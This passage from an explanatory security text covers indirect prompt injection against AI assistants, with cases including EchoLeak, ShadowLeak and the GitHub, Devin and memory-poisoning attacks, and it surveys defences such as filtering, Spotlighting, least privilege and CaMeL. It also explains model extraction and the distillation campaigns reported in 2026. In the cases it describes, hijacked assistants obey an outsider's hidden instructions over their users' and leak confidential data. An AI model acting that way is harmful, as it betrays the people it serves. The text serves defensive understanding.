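The highest-scoring threat in the bank's assessment was a letter containing an instruction that the model follows. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in a document, email or web page rather than from the user. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed this kind of attack, became public in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files the employee is allowed to open and adding what it finds to the model's input.

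### How the data could leave

Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. In their demonstration, an outside attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant, worded like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot put the email in the model's input alongside internal documents, and the model followed the attacker's instructions. Its answer included the address of an image on the attacker's server, and that address contained confidential details from the documents. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. She didn't have to click on anything, and would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

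*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three controls that Aim Security had to get past. A classifier was meant to recognise instructions in incoming text, but it missed Aim Security's because they read like a note to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it overlooked one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites on request. An attacker can study each control and adjust the email until it gets through. Three controls that each stop 90% of attacks therefore can't be assumed to let through only one in a thousand, as they would if they failed independently.

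Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it at 7.5. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the components of both scores. Both rate the ease of attack at 3.9, because an attacker needs no account and no action by the victim. The NVD rates the impact at 3.6, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft rates the impact at 4.7, because it also counts a small loss of integrity and judges that the flaw harms systems beyond Copilot. The scoring formula multiplies the total by 1.08 when a flaw affects other systems, which gives 9.3 after rounding up.

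No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use, and two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation. Outsiders can't easily check this because Microsoft runs the service and a victim would have noticed little.

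Copilot had similar flaws before EchoLeak and possibly after it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. In June 2026 Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory with the same title as the one for EchoLeak. It classes the new flaw as command injection, which may or may not mean that the model followed instructions in its input.

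### Instructions and data in one stream

Web programmers have dealt with a problem that looks much the same. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a bank's website looks up accounts by the name a customer types, and a careless programmer builds the command by joining her text to the end of his own. A thief can type a name followed by some SQL, and the database will run the addition as part of the command. The cure is a parameterised query:

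SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE holder = ?

The database interprets this command before it processes the customer's text. It then puts the text at the question mark, where it can only be compared with the names in the table. If a thief enters SQL, the database treats it as a name and finds no matching account.

A language model has no separate place for data. Copilot's software joins the system prompt, the employee's question and the retrieved emails into one text and splits it into numbered tokens. The model then calculates a likely next token from all the tokens before it, so an outsider's sentence affects the answer through the same calculation as the owner's instructions. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model gives them only as much weight as it learned to give them in training.

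In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C, one of its technical directors. He argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads programmers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. Current models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions, so prompt injection may never be fully removed. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and harm of an attack, and says that if they can't tolerate the remaining risk, they may have to do without a language model for that task.

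David C's argument concerns current models, and a future model might have a separate channel for data. Even that would not settle every case, because the same sentence can be data for one user and an instruction for another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. An assistant asked to summarize the document should only mention the instruction, but one asked to carry out the document's instructions should send the report.

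Vague requests also make attacks easier. "Deal with this letter", for example, gives an attacker more room than "pay £40 to the plumber". *AutoDojo* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks without any defence. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time in the group of tasks that left the most to the assistant's judgement, and 13.9% in the group that left the least.

David C expects trouble if developers ignore the problem. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on unprotected databases, and developers adopted better habits only after a decade of breaches. Microsoft doesn't dispute that the weakness is inherent. In its developer documentation, it tells customers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

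### Filtering the input

An input filter checks text before the model reads it and blocks or removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. The simplest filters search for known phrases. David C warns against this approach because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages, so it can also recognise wording that resembles them.

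Such filters stop careless attacks and reused ones. They are less likely to catch an instruction that fits the subject of the document, such as a line on an invoice telling the assistant to report a lower total. An attacker can also write in a code or language that the model can process but the filter can't. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration against Devin, a coding agent (a model that can take actions through software tools), in which the attacker split the instruction between two web pages. The first page got Devin to start a web server for its files and visit the second page, which got it to open that server to the internet. A filter that checks each page separately may find neither suspicious enough to block.

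Malicious documents are rare, so a filter can block far more harmless documents than malicious ones. Suppose a company's assistant reads 100,000 documents a month and ten contain an injection. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would stop nine attacks and block about 1,000 harmless documents. If the company relaxes the filter to let more of those documents through, it will probably miss more attacks.

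*AutoDojo* tested a filter called PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it, but the filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attack, which changes its wording to suit the defence, still succeeded 8.2% of the time, so testing only the fixed attacks would have made the filter look perfect. Logs can help the company's staff spot adaptive attacks, since an attacker who is still adjusting the text may cause failed tool calls that staff can investigate.

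### Marking text and training the model to rank it

Other defences leave the outside text in place and try to make the model treat it differently. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes one called Spotlighting, which has three versions. The software can put random markers around the outside text, insert a special character throughout it, or convert it into a simple code the model can read. In each version, the system prompt tells the model not to obey any instructions in that text.

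Marking requires few resources and seems to do little damage to ordinary work. *AutoDojo* builds on AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks in which an assistant works with email, banking, travel bookings and Slack messages. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) used AgentDojo's original tasks to test GPT-4o, an older model, during attacks. The model completed 61% of its tasks with no defence, 66% with Spotlighting, 32% with a detector, and 70% when the user's request was repeated after the outside text. These figures measure completed tasks, not blocked attacks, and some tasks are impossible because the injection overwrites the information they need. Still, the results show that a detector can disrupt work more than the attacks do.

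Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. The system prompt comes first, then the user's request, and text from documents and tools has no authority. In one form of this training, the developer shows the model an input containing an injection and two answers, one that follows the injection and one that ignores it. Training then adjusts the weights to make the second answer more likely. After many such pairs, the model also tends to ignore injections it hasn't seen before. This can work against attacks that a separate filter would misread, because the model that interprets the text is also trained to ignore injections. But training doesn't guarantee that it will ignore every injection, and an attacker can look for inputs where it fails.

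*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition that tested this resistance. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and control of a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time, and every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5% rate is a risk when attempts cost nothing. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

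Attack success rates also depend heavily on the test. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts by people in the competition succeeded, compared with 24.6% of a fixed set of attacks in an experiment published in October 2026. In the same experiment, all 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed. The researchers caution against reading this as immunity, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model may succeed.

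### Limiting what the model can reach

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Filters, markings and training are probabilistic. Permissions can be deterministic because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model writes. The general rule in security, called least privilege, is to give each program only the access its task requires.

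The bank protected its customers by using the signed-in person's identity to determine which files the software could open. That rule would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot searched only what the employee herself could open, and the harm came from sending her information to somebody else. Similarly, a letter in Mrs Okafor's file couldn't be used to open another customer's account, but it might be used to send her own details to a fraudster if the bank's chat page loaded images from outside.

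David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between two programmers. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. No company would let a stranger search its files, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search them either. This rule would have blocked EchoLeak, but it would also have made Copilot much less useful, since much of its value lies in combining outside correspondence with internal documents. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's fixes reportedly included options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some situations. An employee who uses such an option may get an answer that omits information from a supplier's latest email.

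Restricting access sometimes makes agents less useful by a smaller amount. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An outsider reported a software problem in a public project and hid instructions in the description. When the project's owner asked the agent to deal with the report, it collected information from his private projects and published it in the public one. An agent with access to only the public project could have fixed the problem just as well, and would have had no private information to publish.

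Trust labels can also be wrong. A company might exempt its own staff's emails from such restrictions, but an employee can be malicious, or an outsider may have taken over her account. In another demonstration, a researcher used invisible characters to hide a command in a legitimate skill, a file of security advice for agents. A user who installed the skill in Claude would have trusted it and seen nothing wrong.

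### Asking the user

Microsoft requires the user's consent for some actions that are useful but too risky to leave to the model. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. An injected instruction therefore can't send an email unseen, but the user still has to notice if something is wrong with the draft.

A user asked to approve an action may not have the information to notice an attack. The instruction could be in white text on a white page, or in a code she can't read. An attack can also leave her task intact and add something to it, such as a second recipient for a report. If the approval screen shows the report but not every recipient, she can't tell who else will receive it. A person who approves dozens of harmless actions a day is also likely to stop reading the requests, so approval works best for a few important actions.

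EchoLeak did not require the employee to approve anything, because displaying an answer didn't count as an action. In another demonstration against Copilot, the user's reply triggered the attack. The user asked for a summary of an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot provided it, then followed the document's hidden instructions and asked whether the summary had helped. Whether the user answered yes or no, Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory, which affected later conversations. Deleting the document would not have removed the stored instruction.

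Companies already try to influence assistants' memories in this way. Researchers at Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button gave the user's assistant the text to summarise and, without the user's agreement, an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The practice is closer to dishonest advertising than to theft, but it shows that injection is now used outside research demonstrations.

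### Checking the output

An output check inspects what the model produces before anyone else receives it, so it can stop an attack that has already succeeded against the model. After a researcher reported that Copilot could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route with ordinary code and took similar steps against some untrusted links. EchoLeak still got through because the code covered most but not all ways of writing a link.

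A simpler rule is to display no links at all, which is how Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q. Users lose some convenience, but the programmers no longer have to recognise every form a dangerous link could take.

An assistant's output can have effects its developers didn't plan for. Chang and colleagues describe a command-line assistant that read a malicious spreadsheet and printed a sequence of control characters containing customer data. The Mac's terminal program interpreted the sequence and sent the data out as part of a request for an internet address. Because the model had only produced text, a check on its tool use would not have detected the leak.

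Where the request starts also affects who can detect it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A hidden instruction in an email could make the research agent search a user's Gmail and send the results in a request to an attacker's web address. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or company network, and only OpenAI could reliably check that traffic.

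Output checks are weakest against false answers. If an injection makes the assistant report a $500 invoice as $50, the reply contains no link or secret for a check to detect. A bank could catch the error by comparing the figure with its own records, but most summaries have no such record to check against.

### CaMeL: separating commands from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to keep instructions separate from data, as a parameterised query does, through a system built around the model rather than changes inside it. It extends a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's parts fit together.

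Suppose an employee writes, "Send our site plan to the delivery contact named in Nordwind's latest email." A privileged model sees her request and a description of the available tools, but never the email. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
message = latest_email(sender="Nordwind")
contact = read_safely("Find the delivery contact's address", message)
drawing = open_file("site plan")
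send_email(to=contact, attachment=drawing)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. For the second line, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the email and returns an address but has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to search for salary records, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can't add a line to the program. The privileged model never reads the instruction. The program is fixed before the quarantined model reads the email, much as a database parses a parameterised query before it receives the customer's text.

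That protects the sequence of actions, which researchers call the control flow. The attacker can still try to change the data. He might get the quarantined model to return his own address, and the program would then send him the site plan while running the same four lines. CaMeL therefore attaches to every value a record, called a capability, of where the value came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. A policy for sending email could block any recipient who isn't allowed to read the attachment, so the attacker wouldn't receive the site plan.

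#### What it stops and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in the original evaluation, CaMeL blocked nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". Later tests found a greater loss of performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which one agent takes the user's request and gives parts of it to others. This is the October experiment in which GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. The researchers made 949 attacks on each of five models, first without CaMeL, then with every agent using it separately, and finally with an extended version called multi-CaMeL.

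| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. CaMeL also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed on the researchers' adapted version of AgentDojo, where the drop was again much smaller for the two strongest models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

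Most failures happened because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds a reference to a second file can open that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it. In some cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without accounting for the change. The privileged model also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, which the researchers had to add to both benchmarks.

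Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the model and the attacker. Nearly all of the average improvement comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older models. For the two strongest models, CaMeL prevented very few attacks because very few had succeeded without it, while the loss of 13.4 points was substantial. A company that expected only attacks like those in the benchmark might reasonably leave CaMeL out. The main reason to use it is that attackers may adapt, and its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising their wording. It makes more sense for an agent that handles payments than for one that suggests meeting times.

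The figures also cover only CaMeL's protection of the control flow, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any security policies. Policies like the one for the site plan would stop more attacks but would probably also block more legitimate work, and someone has to write and maintain them. Nikolaou and colleagues propose checking some policies before the program runs. Their system could reject a plan to disconnect a computer from the network if the plan had no approval step. It can also reject safe plans, because it checks some paths that the program would never take.

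#### Gaps between agents

The few attacks that succeeded against agents with separate CaMeL protection all exploited the same weakness. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send a co-worker a summary of job applicants. One agent coordinated the work, another read the database, and a third sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model therefore treated the hidden instruction as a command and added the extra email to its program.

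Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel. The receiving agent's privileged model can use what arrives in the data channel without reading it. The change lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. However, a known defect in the interpreter can make it miss the influence of untrusted data when that data decides which part of a program runs, and it may then label the result as trusted.

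CaMeL also can't ensure that an answer is true, since a quarantined model that reads a malicious invoice may report the wrong total, and the program will pass it on. It would not have stopped EchoLeak automatically either, because it applies its policies when an agent uses a tool, and the data left when the employee's program displayed an answer. Microsoft would have had to treat displaying an answer as an action with its own policy, such as blocking an outside image if any part of its address comes from an internal document.

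## Copying a model through its interface: the distillation campaigns reported in 2026

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model questions and uses the answers to reconstruct its weights or behaviour. The attacker needs only an account, and no single request has to contain anything suspicious.

### Solving for a small model's weights

Suppose the bank has a small model of its own that estimates the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay, and lets mortgage brokers query it. The model is a logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of the applicant's details, much as the cheque model did with pixels, and converts the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1. With ten details, or features, the formula is:

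p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b

A broker who wants to copy the model has to find the ten weights and the constant b, 11 unknowns in all. He chose the x values, and he can calculate s from each answer as s = ln(p / (1 − p)), so each answer gives him one linear equation. Eleven exact answers determine all the unknowns, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

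If the attacker sets every feature to 0 and the model returns 0.2689, the score s is −1, and so is the bias b. If he then changes the first feature to 1 and the model returns 0.6225, s is 0.5, so the weight w₁ is 1.5. Nine more queries give him the other nine weights, and he can then compute the model's answers himself instead of paying for them.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with the original on all the inputs they tested. They also attacked models in their own accounts on commercial services, including one on Amazon that recognised handwritten digits, which took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents to copy. The number of queries depends on how many unknowns the model has, so training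 it on more data does not make it harder to copy.

The equations for a neural network can't be solved so directly, but an attacker can search for weights that reproduce the network's answers. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a small network with 2,225 unknowns, and the copy matched the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

### Recovering one layer of a production model

Large language models have billions of weights in many layers, and nobody has published a way to recover all of them through an interface. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover the last layer.

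Before a model produces its next token, it reduces the text so far to a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the software converts the logits into probabilities. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand.

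A toy model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens outputs three logits, which form a point in three-dimensional space. Because the model computes all three logits from only two numbers, every output lies on the same plane. Once an attacker has seen two outputs that point in different directions, any third is a weighted sum of those two, so he can conclude that the width is 2. With a real model, he sends random prompts until new outputs stop adding new directions, and the number of directions is his estimate of the width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

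From the same outputs, the attacker can recover W only as multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. This is because many ways of scaling or mixing the hidden numbers can be offset by a matching change in W. For example, doubling the hidden numbers and halving the weights in W would leave every output unchanged.

Commercial services did not return the full list of logits, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct it. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens, so that these appeared in the top five alongside the token that normally came first. They compared the four log probabilities with that token's and subtracted the bias to get the four logits relative to that token's. Repeating this for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, four at a time,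 takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt, but finding the model's width, h, requires the logits of only slightly more than h tokens.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
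| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues did not recover any earlier layers and saw no obvious way to recover them. They also found no immediate practical use for the layer they did recover. Their result matters mainly because nobody had extracted exact information about a deployed transformer before.

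OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest refusing requests that use both the bias option and log probabilities, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. A provider could also replace the bias option with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack but inconvenience developers who use the bias to steer a model's wording.

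### Copying behaviour

A competitor usually has little need for a model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, stores its answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student gives similar answers. The student can have a different number of layers and hidden width, so its weights need not resemble the teacher's.

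An exact copy of a model's weights would behave like the original on every input, but a thief would probably have to break into the computers that store them. A distilled student model resembles its teacher only as far as the prompts and its own capacity allow. If a developer asks the teacher only about programming, the student will learn little about medicine. The student may also fail to learn which requests the teacher refuses, because the developer has no reason to collect refusals.

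The teacher can also write new tasks for the student to practise, or grade the student's attempts. The grades give the developer a reward signal for reinforcement learning (training that makes highly rated behaviour more likely). Developers particularly value reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer, because this working shows the student how to solve a hard problem as well as the correct answer.

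Distillation is a standard technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Google sells tools for it. It becomes model extraction when the owner of the model being distilled has not given permission.

### Anthropic's February report

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China.

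| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
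| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. In some prompts, it asked the model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reasoning may differ from how the model originally reached the answer, but it can still serve as training data. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

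Anthropic expresses high confidence in all three attributions and reports that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Metadata that points to named employees is stronger evidence than timing, since a reseller's customers might also switch quickly to a new model. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it has long supported US controls on chip exports. In the same post, it argues that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends significantly on American models and that this strengthens the case for those controls. Anthropic can tell from its logs who asked for answers, but not how much those answers improved the models. Measuring that would require training the same student model with and without them.

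Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The use of fake accounts is easier to judge than the training on the model's answers. If the companies had used their real names and paid for every answer, they would still have broken Anthropic's terms, but the case would look more like a contract dispute.

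### What others reported, and what followed

Google and OpenAI had made similar complaints eleven days earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract the reasoning of Google's Gemini model. Google normally shows users only a summary of that reasoning. The attackers told Gemini to write its reasoning in the user's own language, apparently to get the full text and use it to train a model in languages other than English. Google recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

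Google blames companies and researchers around the world for distillation attacks, and observed no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. In written testimony to a US House committee in April, Mahmood listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks, though Google's own description is not limited to Chinese firms.

In a memo to the House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also claimed that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The News.

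In an April memo reported by ASIS International, White House official Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on the large-scale distillation of American models by AI companies based in China. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The advisory makes the attributions more credible, but the agencies may have relied partly on records from the companies that first made them.

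Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for all three companies. Alibaba's operators allegedly added to every request a fixed instruction that made Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

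Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used their own customers' requests as distillation prompts, secretly forwarding some of them to Claude. Moonshot allegedly then showed its customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. Such prompts are harder to recognise as distillation because they come from real people with real tasks. The practice also sends customers' questions, and any confidential material in them, to a company they didn't choose.

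### Why a limit per account fails

The most familiar control on an interface is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests a user can send in a given time. In an example from the OWASP AI Exchange, an attack that needs 10,000 queries would take 167 hours, about a week, under a limit of one query a minute. This gives the provider time to notice the attack.

With several accounts, the attacker divides that time by their number:

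time = queries needed / (limit per account × number of accounts)

With 100 accounts, the same attack takes 100 minutes. Anthropic found one network of resold access that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If half of those accounts each asked one question, the attack would be over within a minute. To make it take a week again, the provider would have to limit each account to one question every two weeks, which no honest customer would accept.

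The figures that Infobae takes from Anthropic's September report show how ordinary each account can look:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 282 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Almost 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 |

These averages assume that all the accounts were active throughout. A casual chatbot user might send six requests a day, and a programmer's coding agent could send several hundred. A limit strict enough to slow Moonshot's campaign would affect almost everyone, while one that stopped Alibaba's might inconvenience only the heaviest users.

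#### Making accounts harder to get

Because these campaigns rely on many accounts, providers try to make accounts harder to open. Authentication ties requests to an identity, and the OWASP AI Exchange recommends multifactor authentication, tests that are hard to automate, and identity checks to discourage people from opening many accounts. RAND's guide also lists unique access tokens for each application as a control against model theft. Anthropic tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers had exploited most often.

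Honest users in those groups bear much of the burden. A student may have no official proof of her status, and a two-person company may wait days for approval that a large firm gets at once. Professional account sellers can spread the cost of getting past the checks over many customers. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* (2026), Anthropic believes that resale networks control hundreds of thousands of accounts, using false identities and stolen payment details. When a provider closes one account, another may soon replace it.

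#### Limits across accounts

A provider can instead cap a model's total use across all accounts. This slows down an attacker with 20,000 accounts, but the attacker's requests count towards the same cap as everyone else's, so honest customers may be refused service.

A more precise method is to work out which accounts belong together and treat them as one user. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing linked DeepSeek's accounts, for example. But employees of one company or students at one university may also share a payment method and a network address, and a provider that links them wrongly could suspend all of them for one person's behaviour. Carlini and colleagues also point out that enforcing limits across accounts creates a privacy risk, because the provider has to keep and compare all its users' queries in one pool.

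Even that pool covers only one provider. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one route is blocked. Some of the traffic reaches Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, so Anthropic shares technical indicators with those companies and with other AI companies. Sharing makes the whole campaign easier to see, but if one company wrongly flags a customer, that customer may have trouble with the others too.

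### Resource exhaustion

The same limits protect against resource exhaustion, in which an attacker uses so much of a model's computing capacity that others can't use it or the owner can't afford to run it. Conventional websites face floods of requests too, but one request to a language model can take far more computation than another that looks similar from outside. A limit of sixty requests a minute would allow sixty 100-token questions, which give the model 6,000 tokens to read, but also sixty requests that each contain a 100,000-token document, which give it six million.

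RAND therefore pairs a limit on requests from each source with a control that tracks how much computing each user or request consumes. The bank rents its model and pays for what it uses, so an attack might leave it with an enormous bill rather than a service failure. A spending cap would protect its budget, but the assistant would stop answering customers once an attacker had used up the allowance.

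Agents need further limits because one request can set off a long chain of actions. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends capping each agent's tool calls and steps, and ending the task cleanly when the agent reaches a cap. Teams that use agents for long jobs will sometimes lose work this way. The OWASP AI Exchange also warns that limits may be unsuitable for systems that must handle every case immediately, such as emergency dispatch or fraud detection.

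Limits on total use generally work better against resource exhaustion attacks than against distillation. An attacker trying to overwhelm a service has to send many requests in a short time, and the operator can see the load even if the requests come from thousands of accounts. Someone collecting training data can spread the same number of requests over three months and never come near the service's capacity.

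### Returning less information

A provider can also make each answer less useful to a copier. If the bank rounded its loan probabilities to two decimal places, the broker would receive 0.27 and 0.62 and calculate the first weight as 1.48 instead of 1.5. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to this kind of attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the attack still worked much better than attacks that used no probabilities.

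If the bank returned only "approve" or "decline", the broker would have to search for applicants on the border between the two. For linear models of this kind, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with an exact method, fifty times as many as with probabilities. With an approximate method, they needed 827 queries to make a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. Withholding the probabilities would slow copying but not prevent it, and honest brokers could no longer tell an applicant who narrowly missed approval from one with no chance.

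A language model's text is the product its customers pay for, so its owner can't withhold it in the same way. The owner can withhold the reasoning behind the text, as Google does by showing summaries, but this makes it harder for developers to work out why a model made a mistake. Attackers also try to make the model reveal the hidden reasoning, as in the campaigns against Gemini and Claude. CNN Chile mentions one laboratory's test of 12,000 requests, each with a different trick.

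RAND's table of controls includes the more drastic option of replacing the deployed model with a less capable one. That reduces what anyone can copy, but paying customers lose the same abilities. It may suit a company that can reserve its strongest model for a few customers it knows well.

### Watching for patterns

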